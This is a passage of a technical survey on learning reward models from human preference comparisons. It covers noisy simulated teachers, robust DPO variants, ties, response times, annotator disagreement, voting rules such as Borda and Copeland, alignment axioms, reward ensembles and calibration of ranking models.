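Researchers can control errors completely if a program answers the comparisons. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark with six such teachers, each of which knows the true reward:

| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always chooses the clip with the higher total reward |
| Stoc | Chooses with logistic noise |
| Mistake | Answers like Oracle, but flips 10% of answers |
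| Skip | Gives no answer if both clips have a low total reward |
| Equal | Reports a tie if the totals are close |
| Myopic | Gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the next one |

In a ten-step clip, the Myopic teacher gives the first step 39% of the weight of the last. It always gives the same answer to the same pair of clips, so its errors are repeatable.

Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms on two simulated walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, running each combination ten times. One algorithm was an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method. The other, PEBBLE, also explores before asking for any comparisons and relabels all its past experience whenever the reward model changes. Both learned fairly efficiently from Oracle, Skip and Equal but often performed poorly with Mistake and Stoc, the two teachers that give random wrong answers. In the harder walking task, Equal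 and Skip were more useful than Oracle. Oracle always names a winner, even when two clips are almost equally good, and the logistic loss then pushes their rewards apart.

Each teacher had only one fault, so the results don't show how faults combine. The reward models also assumed ordinary logistic choice and received no information about the type of fault. Later work on robust methods, such as *RIME* (2024), reused several of these teachers.

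### Tests of robust losses

Luo and colleagues compared several corrections on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Their own method, RW-DPO, gives every comparison a reliability weight *w* between 0 and 1, and models the recorded answer as

P(recorded answer) = *w* × P(same preference) + (1 − *w*) × P(opposite preference)

The algorithm accepts an answer as given if its weight is 1, ignores it if the weight is 1/2, and reverses it if the weight is 0. It starts with ordinary DPO, lowers the weights of answers that strongly contradict the fitted policy, then retrains and repeats. A penalty on low weights keeps most weights at exactly 1. Another method, PLC-DPO, uses the reward difference to estimate whether each answer is correct, flipped or a tie, and mixes the corresponding losses.

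The training data were 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback, of which the researchers randomly flipped up to 30%. They gave rDPO and cDPO the true flip rate. The table shows how often a separate reward model preferred each policy's responses to those of DPO trained without added flips:

| Method | No added flips | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
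| cDPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

The two methods that treat comparisons individually did best, but probably not because they found the flipped answers. RW-DPO lowered the weights of only about 30% of the flipped answers, along with 11–13% of the correct ones. PLC-DPO's corrections fell on flipped answers no more often than chance, yet its win rates were as high as RW-DPO's. Both methods also beat DPO without added flips, so some of their advantage must come from something else, such as less overfitting or errors in the original labels.

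Those labels came from GPT-4, the flips were random and independent, and a reward model scored the results. The test therefore covers the easiest kind of error to correct and gives little evidence about repeatable human errors.

### Ties and refusals

When people find two options equally good or cannot compare them, a forced choice is nearly random. For ties, Christiano and colleagues averaged the losses for the two possible choices, which in effect counted each tie as half a win for each clip.

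A model can instead treat a tie as a third possible answer. In a version that the statistician Roger Davidson proposed in 1970, the probabilities of choosing *a*, reporting a tie and choosing *b* are proportional to

*v*(*a*), ν√(*v*(*a*)*v*(*b*)) and *v*(*b*)

where ν sets how common ties are. With weights of 4 and 1 and ν = 1, the probabilities are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. Counting each tie as half a win gives 5/7 against 2/7, which reduces the odds from 4 to 2.5. Discarding the ties preserves the correct odds of 4.

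In some tie models, discarding ties changes the odds. In a 1967 model by Rao and Kupper, people report a tie whenever the noisy difference in utility is below a threshold. With the same weights and a threshold of ln 2, the option with the higher weight wins 67% of comparisons, ties 22% and loses 11%, and discarding the ties raises its odds to 6. Wang and colleagues left ties out when they trained their reward models, and so does *ResponseRank*, so the effect on reward sizes depends on why people reported ties.

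Refusals to compare clips leave gaps in the data. B-Pref's Skip teacher never compares two poor clips, so a reward model gets no direct information about which is worse. The guarantee that Fotakis and colleagues prove for rankings with ties does not cover such gaps, because it requires that, for every instance, each pair of labels has at least some fixed probability of appearing in a strict order.

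### Label rankers that abstain

A label ranker can also decline to order two labels. *Label Ranking with Abstention* (Cheng and Hüllermeier, 2011) aims to improve a method in which many label rankers vote on each pair. The method predicts *a* over *b* only if the share of votes for *a* exceeds a threshold, such as 60%. If the shares are 70% for *a* over *b*, 70% for *b* over *c* and 55% for *a* over *c*, it predicts the first two preferences but not the third, which violates transitivity. At low thresholds, the predictions can even form a cycle. The method therefore searches for a threshold that produces no cycles and then adds the preferences needed for transitivity.

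Cheng and Hüllermeier prove that these repairs are unnecessary if the probabilities come from a Plackett–Luce model or a Mallows model with a standard distance, because the predictions are then transitive for any threshold of at least one half. For Plackett–Luce this follows from the product rule. If the odds of *a* over *b* and of *b* over *c* both exceed a number *k* ≥ 1, the odds of *a* over *c* exceed *k*², and therefore *k*. For example, if *a*, *b* and *c* have weights of 4, 2 and 1, the probabilities of *a* ≻ *b*, *b* ≻ *c* and *a* ≻ *c* are 67%, 67% and 80%. A threshold of 60% gives the full ranking *abc*, while 70% gives only *a* ≻ *c* and leaves *b* unordered.

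They measured completeness as the share of pairs that the ranker orders, and correctness as the number of correctly ordered pairs minus the number of wrongly ordered pairs, divided by the sum of the two. Their method generally balanced completeness and correctness better than the voting method did, for example on the vowel data.

A probability near one half can mean that people are divided, that they answer carelessly or that there are too few similar examples, and a threshold does not distinguish these cases. Flipped answers also cause unnecessary abstentions. If 10% of answers are flipped, a true rate of 85% becomes an observed rate of 78%, so a ranker with a threshold of 80% would leave the pair unordered.

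### Response time and stated strength

Additional information about each answer, such as response time, could help to separate weak preferences from mistakes. People tend to answer faster when their preference is stronger, so a pair with many slow answers is probably close. *ResponseRank* uses such signals to rank comparisons by strength of preference. Because some people are faster than others, it compares response times only within groups of similar comparisons, such as those made by one annotator.

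Suppose an annotator chose *a* over *b* in 1.2 seconds and *c* over *d* in 2.3 seconds. The faster choice is treated as the stronger preference, so the target ranking puts the reward difference between *a* and *b* first, the difference between *c* and *d* second and a fixed value of 0 last. The zero ensures that the model also learns the direction of each preference. The loss is the negative logarithm of the ranking's Plackett–Luce probability, with the differences as utilities. Differences of 2 and 0.5, respectively, give a loss of 0.78, and swapping the two differences gives 1.93. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss is 0.60 in both cases, because it ignores which preference was stronger. With only one comparison in a group, the two losses are identical.

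In simulations with artificial response times, the method needed 61–83% as much data as an ordinary Bradley–Terry model to reach the same performance. The researchers then tested three signals on MultiPref, which contains answers from 227 crowdworkers. Agreement among the four annotators of each pair worked best, raising the score on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 percentage points. With this signal, the model matched the ordinary one using about 30% fewer pairs, though this doesn't count the extra answers needed to measure agreement.

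Using annotators' own statements of whether a preference was clear or slight raised the score by only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Response times performed poorly, but annotators also filled in categories and wrote justifications for each comparison, so the times may have reflected that work more than the difficulty of the choice.

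## Disagreement between people

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 comparisons of two responses, and 600 of them favour *a*. All the judges may be unsure, each with a 60% chance of choosing *a*. Alternatively, 60% of them may firmly prefer *a* and 40% firmly prefer *b*. If each judge answers once, both populations produce the same data, however many judges there are.

Asking each judge the same question twice would distinguish the two cases. Unsure judges would repeat their first answer 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while judges with firm opinions would always repeat it. This works only if the dataset records which answers came from the same person. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context, which includes anything that affects a judge's answer but is not an input to the reward model, such as the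 judge's identity or criterion.

### Same rate, different populations

Hidden context matters because a preference rate doesn't determine which option is better for people on average. If every judge answers with logistic noise, both of these populations prefer *a* to *b* 60% of the time:

| Population | Reward of *a* minus reward of *b* | Preference for *a* | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
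| Everyone agrees | 0.41 for everyone | 60% | 0.41 |
| A minority strongly disagrees | 1 for 82% of people, −6 for 18% | 60% | −0.26 |

In the second population, *b* has the higher average reward. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that such pairs of populations exist unless the probability of a choice is a linear function of the difference in reward.

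Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. This slightly improves the advice for most users but greatly harms the few who need the grant to afford college.

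Some goals depend on more than the average value of a response. The survey by Halpern and colleagues compares a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. Both average 2, but someone who dislikes unequal results would choose the first. One comparison per person doesn't provide enough information to make that choice, because each response would be chosen 50% of the time whether everyone was indifferent or the population was evenly split between strong opposing preferences. According to the survey, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the mix of preferences in the population under mild structural conditions.

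### How one reward model combines judgements

A Bradley–Terry model fitted to pooled answers has to give each response a single utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the model ranks responses by Borda score if judges compare all pairs equally often and the utilities are unrestricted. The 2026 survey traces the result's long history in statistics back to Zermelo.

The proof is short. At the maximum likelihood estimate, the predicted number of wins for each option equals its actual number. With equally many comparisons of every pair, this means

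*S*(*i*) = Σⱼ 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(*i*) − *r*(*j*)))

where *S*(*i*) is the Borda score. If *i* has a higher utility than *k*, the model expects *i* to do better than *k* against every opponent, so *i* also has the higher Borda score.

In the earlier population where 51% of people rank the options *abc* and 49% rank them *bca*, the model therefore puts *b* first, although a majority prefers *a* to both of the others. The fitted utilities of *a*, *b* and *c* are 0, 0.71 and −0.80. They predict every comparison badly:

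| Comparison | Actual rate | Bradley–Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| *a* over *b* | 51% | 33% |
| *a* over *c* | 51% | 69% |
| *b* over *c* | 100% | 82% |

As with the cycle of 2/3 majorities, the order also depends on how often judges compare each pair. If they almost never compare *b* with *c*, the ranking depends mostly on the two pairs that *a* wins, so *a* comes first. With 4,800 comparisons of *a* with each of the others, *a* comes first as long as there are fewer than 100 comparisons of *b* with *c*. With more than 100, *b* comes first, even though no one's opinion has changed.

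In language model training, the pairs being compared usually come from a model's own responses, so the responses it produces affect how responses are ranked, as the comparison policy does in IPO.

Data cleaning can also change the result. The 2026 survey notes that many developers replace each set of votes with the majority's choice before training. This turns the Borda rule into the Copeland rule, which ranks each option by how many others it beats in a majority vote. In the 51/49 population, *a* beats both rivals, so the same votes now put *a* first.

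### Near-duplicates

Suppose 60% of people rank three responses *abc*, 25% rank them *bac* and 15% *bca*. The Borda scores are 1.45 for *a*, 1.40 for *b* and 0.15 for *c*. Adding a paraphrase of *c* that everyone ranks next to *c* raises the scores of *a* and *b* to 2.30 and 2.40, so *b* overtakes *a*. This happens because everyone prefers *b* to *c*, while only 85% prefer *a* to *c*, and that difference now counts twice.

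In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) expect such clones to be common among chatbot responses. The survey describes a correction by Procaccia and colleagues, which gives a response less weight when many similar responses surround it. Each comparison is then weighted by the product of its two responses' weights. If *c* and its paraphrase each have half the weight of the other responses, *a* comes first again.

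The correction requires a measure of how similar two texts are, so the result depends on which measure the developer chooses. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) notes that most research connecting voting theory with alignment treats the options as unstructured, without any such measure.

### What the Borda rule rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda score replaces each person's utilities with percentiles. An option's score is the share of options that a person likes less than it, averaged over people. So a student who values the grant information 20 times as much as anything else counts the same as one who barely prefers it.

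This limits the influence of people with extreme preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that this can be an advantage, since it could be dangerous to cater to whoever feels most strongly. The rule also favours compromises, such as *b* in the 51/49 population, which nobody ranks last. The usual objection is that it rewards bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

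The Bradley–Terry order from pooled comparisons matches the order of average utilities if people's departures from the average are independent between options and have the same distribution for every option, under a mild condition on that distribution. The Pell Grant example violates the same-distribution assumption because opinions differ much more about the grant information than about other content.

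The Borda rule gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. In the 51/49 population, the majority could falsely report *acb* instead of *abc*. The Borda scores of *a*, *b* and *c* would then be 1.02, 0.98 and 1.00, so their favourite, *a*, would win. Other methods have this problem too. Conitzer and colleagues describe an evaluator who thinks a response deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6. Reporting 0 instead of 3 lowers the average from 5 to 4. Using the median would remove this incentive, because it would stay at 6.

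### The case for choosing a voting rule

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision. Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should use it to choose a rule openly, because training a reward model on pooled data already applies one without saying so. They illustrate the importance of the choice with 23 voters:

| Number of voters | Ranking |
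|---|---|
| 4 | *abc* |
| 4 | *acb* |
| 9 | *bca* |
| 4 | *cab* |
| 2 | *cba* |

Three voting rules each put a different option first. The Borda rule produces the order *cba*. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places, produces *abc*. The pairwise majorities form a cycle, which ranked pairs breaks by discarding the narrowest majority (12 to 11 for *a* over *b*), producing *bca*.

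No rule for combining people's rankings satisfies every reasonable requirement. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings into a group ranking. He required the group ranking to follow any unanimous preference, and its order of two options to depend only on how individuals order those two. With three or more options, only a dictatorship, in which the group ranking always follows one person's, meets both requirements. The second requirement is called "independence of irrelevant alternatives". The condition on choice probabilities in Luce's axiom has the same name, but Arrow's requirement concerns how a group ranking depends on individual rankings.

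Conitzer and colleagues suggest several ways to make the aggregation explicit:

- Several people rank the same responses, and a chosen voting rule combines their rankings before the reward model learns from them.
- A model learns to predict each person's ratings from features of that person. The developer then simulates ratings for a representative sample of the population and combines them.
- The system generates many candidate responses to each prompt, simulates a vote on them and returns the winner.

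The second and third methods let a developer correct for an unrepresentative group of annotators, but only if the model accurately predicts the missing people's opinions. Choosing a voting rule also doesn't settle whose preferences should count. Conitzer and colleagues present their paper as an agenda and say these questions need much more research.

### When training reverses a unanimous preference

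Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, tested reward learning against two axioms. Pareto optimality requires the learned ranking to put *a* above *b* whenever everyone prefers *a* to *b*. Pairwise majority consistency requires the learned ranking to agree with the majority on every pair whenever the reward model can represent a ranking that does.

They considered rewards that are linear in fixed features of each response, and proved that Bradley–Terry training can violate both axioms. The proof covers a broad class of convex loss functions. A version of their example uses six responses with two features each:

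| Response | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 2 | 1 |
| *a*′ | 1.99 | 1 |
| *b* | 1 | 1 |
| *b*′ | 0.99 | 1 |
| *c* | 0 | 0 |
| *c*′ | −0.01 | 0.005 |

Suppose 60% of people weight the two features by 1 and 4, and 40% weight them by −1 and 0. Both groups give *c*′ a reward 0.01 higher than *c*, so everyone prefers *c*′. However, the groups disagree about every comparison between members of different pairs (*a* and *a*′, *b* and *b*′, *c* and *c*′). The loss depends mostly on these comparisons because the features differ much more in them. The best fit gives the features weights of about 0.27 and 0, so *c*′ gets a slightly lower reward than *c*, contrary to everyone's preference. The fit also violates majority consistency, because the ranking of the 60% group agrees with every majority and is linear.

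This could not happen with unrestricted utilities, because the Borda rule respects unanimity. Restricting utilities to linear functions causes the failure, because changing the order of *c* and *c*′ would also change the predictions for all the other pairs.

Ge and colleagues propose a method based on the Copeland rule. It first lists the unanimous preferences, which the final ranking must respect. It then considers the responses that a linear reward could put first, and gives first place to the one that beats the most other responses by majority. It fills the remaining places in the same way. The resulting ranking satisfies both axioms. A rule that uses only the direction of each majority, without the separate check for unanimity, cannot always satisfy Pareto optimality when rewards are linear.

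### How serious are these objections?

Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical and that they did not aim to outperform existing methods. In the example above, the reversed responses are nearly identical, so choosing the wrong one would matter little. Developers also often train a reward model's features along with its final layer instead of keeping them fixed. But according to the 2026 survey, Hollender and Kraiczy later showed that the failure also occurs with richer classes of reward functions. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents a practical algorithm that violates the two axioms less often than linear Bradley–Terry training does. The algorithm can handle incomplete or cyclic preferences, and its tests included real data.

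Another way to judge a rule is by its distortion, which is the highest possible average reward divided by the average reward the rule achieves, in the worst case consistent with the comparisons. The survey reports results by Gölz and colleagues for people whose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and who choose with logistic noise. The factor η multiplies the reward difference in the logistic formula, so a higher η means more consistent answers. For the Borda winner, the worst-case distortion grows at least in proportion to η and at most in proportion to η².

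With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below about η/2 when η is large. Nash learning from human feedback, which seeks a policy that no other policy beats, achieves this limit. These results support the criticism of Borda-based training, but much of the possible loss comes from the data and would remain under any voting rule. The results describe worst cases, so they don't show how much reward typical systems lose.

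### Predicting a range of utilities

One remedy is to have a single model predict a distribution of utilities for each response. In the simpler version of the method by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the model predicts a mean utility and a standard deviation σ for each response, and preferences follow Thurstone's law with a correlation of zero. A large σ indicates that judgements of the response vary.

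They tested the method on comparisons in which annotators had chosen the more helpful response in half the cases and the more harmless one in the other half. The method estimates the share of the variation in utility that the response's text explains. This share was 89% for a model trained on helpfulness alone, 77% for harmlessness alone and 53% for the combined data. The method therefore detected the conflict without labels showing which criterion applied to each comparison.

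The researchers then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response higher for 25.1% of these prompts. A second version of the new method, which assigns probabilities to a fixed list of utility values, did so for 32.1% when it scored responses by the mean of the predicted distribution, and for 13.4% when it used the 1% quantile, a very low point of that distribution. This version judged helpfulness with 66.2% accuracy, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

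This caution penalises any response that people disagree about. That is useful when they disagree about harm, but it would also penalise the Pell Grant information. The method cannot distinguish a large σ caused by divided opinions from one caused by unsure judges, since it learns from the same pairwise data in either case.

### Several reward functions

Other methods train a separate reward model for each group or person. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) points out that small groups may provide too little data and that people with the same recorded characteristics can disagree sharply. Personalised models may also create echo chambers.

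Their own method learns an ensemble, a small set of reward functions with weights that add up to 1. It doesn't need identities or groups. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the functions that prefer *a* equals the share of annotators who prefer *a*. For the 51/49 population, a function that ranks the options *abc* with weight 0.51 and another that ranks them *bca* with weight 0.49 form a perfectly calibrated ensemble, whereas the single Bradley–Terry model was wrong by 18 percentage points on every pair.

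A small ensemble can represent a large population approximately. If a share *p* of the population prefers *a* and *k* people are drawn at random, the expected squared error of the sample's share is *p*(1 − *p*)/*k*, which is at most 1/(4*k*). Some ensemble of 25 functions therefore has an average squared error of 0.01 or less. Halpern and colleagues prove, however, that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard, even for one prompt with every preference rate known.

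In practice, they train the functions one at a time:

1. Train a reward model to match the share of annotators who chose each response.
2. For each pair, subtract the ensemble's prediction from the actual share.
3. Train another reward model on these remaining errors and add it to the ensemble.
4. Recalculate the weights, and return to step 2 until the error on separate data stops falling.

If 70% of annotators prefer *a* and the first function also prefers *a*, the ensemble predicts that 100% prefer *a*. The remaining error of −30 points pushes the next function towards *b*. Weights of 0.7 on the first function and 0.3 on the second would then match the annotators.

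They tested ensembles of up to eight models on four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. The preferences came from people in three datasets and from model-based scores in the fourth. On all four, ensembles of two to four models had a lower squared error than any single fixed ordering of the responses could achieve. A fixed ordering has to predict 0% or 100% for every pair, so its squared error on a 60/40 pair is at least 0.16. A single Bradley–Terry model can predict 60%, but the test did not compare the ensembles with such predictions. The test shows that several orderings describe annotators better than one, but not that they predict vote shares better than an ordinary reward model.

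Developers can train a separate policy on each function. The system can then show the user responses from all the policies, choose the policy that suits the user, or pick a policy at random according to the weights. Halpern and colleagues think a neutral answer or a refusal may be safer than any of these options for contested topics.

Pairwise calibration does not recover the original groups, because different mixtures of rankings can have the same pairwise rates. For a population split evenly between *bac* and *cab*, an ensemble that gives equal weight to *abc* and *cba* is perfectly calibrated, but it never ranks *b* first, as half the population does.

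### Calibration for rankings

Thies and colleagues define several kinds of calibration for models that predict a distribution over rankings:

- Full-ranking calibration: among all instances for which the model predicts the same distribution, every ranking occurs as often as predicted.
- Sub-ranking calibration: the same holds for the order of every set of *k* labels, ignoring the others. With *k* = 2, this concerns pairwise comparisons.
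- Top-*k* calibration: the same holds for the first *k* places.

Full-ranking calibration implies the other two, because the probability of a partial result is the sum of the probabilities of the full rankings that contain it. The reverse is not generally true, and neither of the weaker kinds implies the other. The table combines two of the paper's examples, and in both, all six rankings are equally common.

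| Event | True probability | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *abc* | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| *acb* | 1/6 | 1/12 | 0 |
| *bac* | 1/6 | 1/12 | 1/3 |
| *bca* | 1/6 | 1/12 | 0 |
| *cab* | 1/6 | 1/12 | 1/3 |
| *cba* | 1/6 | 1/3 | 0 |
| *a* before *b* | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| *a* before *c* | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| *b* before *c* | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| *a* first | 1/3 | 5/12 | 1/3 |
| *b* first | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
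| *c* first | 1/3 | 5/12 | 1/3 |

Model 1 gives the correct probability for every pair. For example, the probability that *a* ranks before *b* is 1/3 for *abc* plus 1/12 each for *acb* and *cab*, or 1/2 in total. But the model describes a population divided into two opposing camps, when every ranking is equally popular. It also gives *b* half the true probability of being a person's favourite. Model 2 predicts favourites correctly but gets every pair wrong.

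A Plackett–Luce model would have the opposite error, failing to represent a real division. If the population were divided as Model 1 predicts, every pairwise rate would be 1/2, and a Plackett–Luce model could match these rates only with equal weights. It would then predict all six rankings with equal probability.

Thies and colleagues also define a weaker form, rankwise calibration, which groups instances only by the predicted probability of one particular ranking. Suppose a model predicts *abc* with a probability of 30% for both younger and older people, but predicts different probabilities for the other rankings. If 20% of younger people and 40% of older people rank the labels *abc*, and the groups are equally large, the prediction is correct on average but wrong for each group. Rankwise calibration allows this, but full-ranking calibration rules it out because the model's full predictions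 for the two groups differ. Even a model with perfect full-ranking calibration can be uninformative, for example if it predicts the population's overall distribution for everyone.

### Tests on films and political parties

Thies and colleagues tested several label rankers on two datasets of human preferences. The movies data contain 602 people's rankings of 15 films, which the researchers derived from star ratings. The political data contain 170 people's rankings of six German parties, with answers to survey questions as features.

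The researchers measured the expected calibration error by grouping predictions with similar probabilities, comparing each group's average prediction with how often the event occurred, and averaging the differences. For example, if predictions averaging 80% come true 70% of the time, that group has an error of 0.10.

RPC was the best calibrated method for pairs. Plackett–Luce and Mallows models were generally poorly calibrated. A classifier that treats each ranking as a separate category did well in some tests but poorly on pairs in both datasets.

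The comparison favours RPC in that its classifiers included Platt scaling, which corrects predicted probabilities after training, while the descriptions of the other methods mention no such correction. The Mallows model also used the same central ranking and λ for everyone, so it couldn't adapt to individuals, unlike the instance-based version of Cheng and colleagues. The political dataset is so small that each test in the fivefold cross-validation covered only about 34 people, so chance alone could produce noticeable errors.

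Calibration error becomes uninformative for long rankings. Fifteen films have about 1.3 trillion possible rankings, so nearly all predicted probabilities and their errors are close to zero. Thies and colleagues recommend testing pairs first, and testing longer rankings only if the error for pairs is acceptable. They consider a model with an error above 0.1 clearly uncalibrated.

### Reward models and designated correct answers

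Thies and colleagues found that better calibrated reward models tended to score higher on RewardBench 2, which designates one of four responses to each prompt as correct. This relationship was strongest for safety and for detecting off-topic responses, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. They suggest that quality varies more gradually in the first two categories, while a small error can make a mathematical answer completely wrong.

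Two models can be equally accurate but differently calibrated, because accuracy depends only on which response has the highest score. If the four scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the Plackett–Luce formula gives the first response a 48% chance of being best. Doubling the scores raises this to 71% without changing the order, so the model becomes much more confident but its accuracy stays the same.

The benchmark cannot show whether a model represents human disagreement. Suppose that for each prompt, 60% of people prefer one response and 40% prefer another, and the benchmark marks the more popular one as correct. A reward model that predicts 60% for the popular response matches people's preferences exactly, but it has a large calibration error because that response is always marked correct. A model that predicts 100% appears perfectly calibrated, although 40% of people prefer the other response. The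 calibration test also left out the benchmark's "Ties" category, in which several answers can be correct.

To test whether a model represents disagreement, researchers need several people's answers to the same comparison, as in MultiPref, but a few answers give only a rough estimate of the population's view. If 60% of the population prefers *a* and four annotators judge each pair, a model that correctly predicts 60% still has an average squared error of 0.06, because the share who prefer *a* varies between groups of four.
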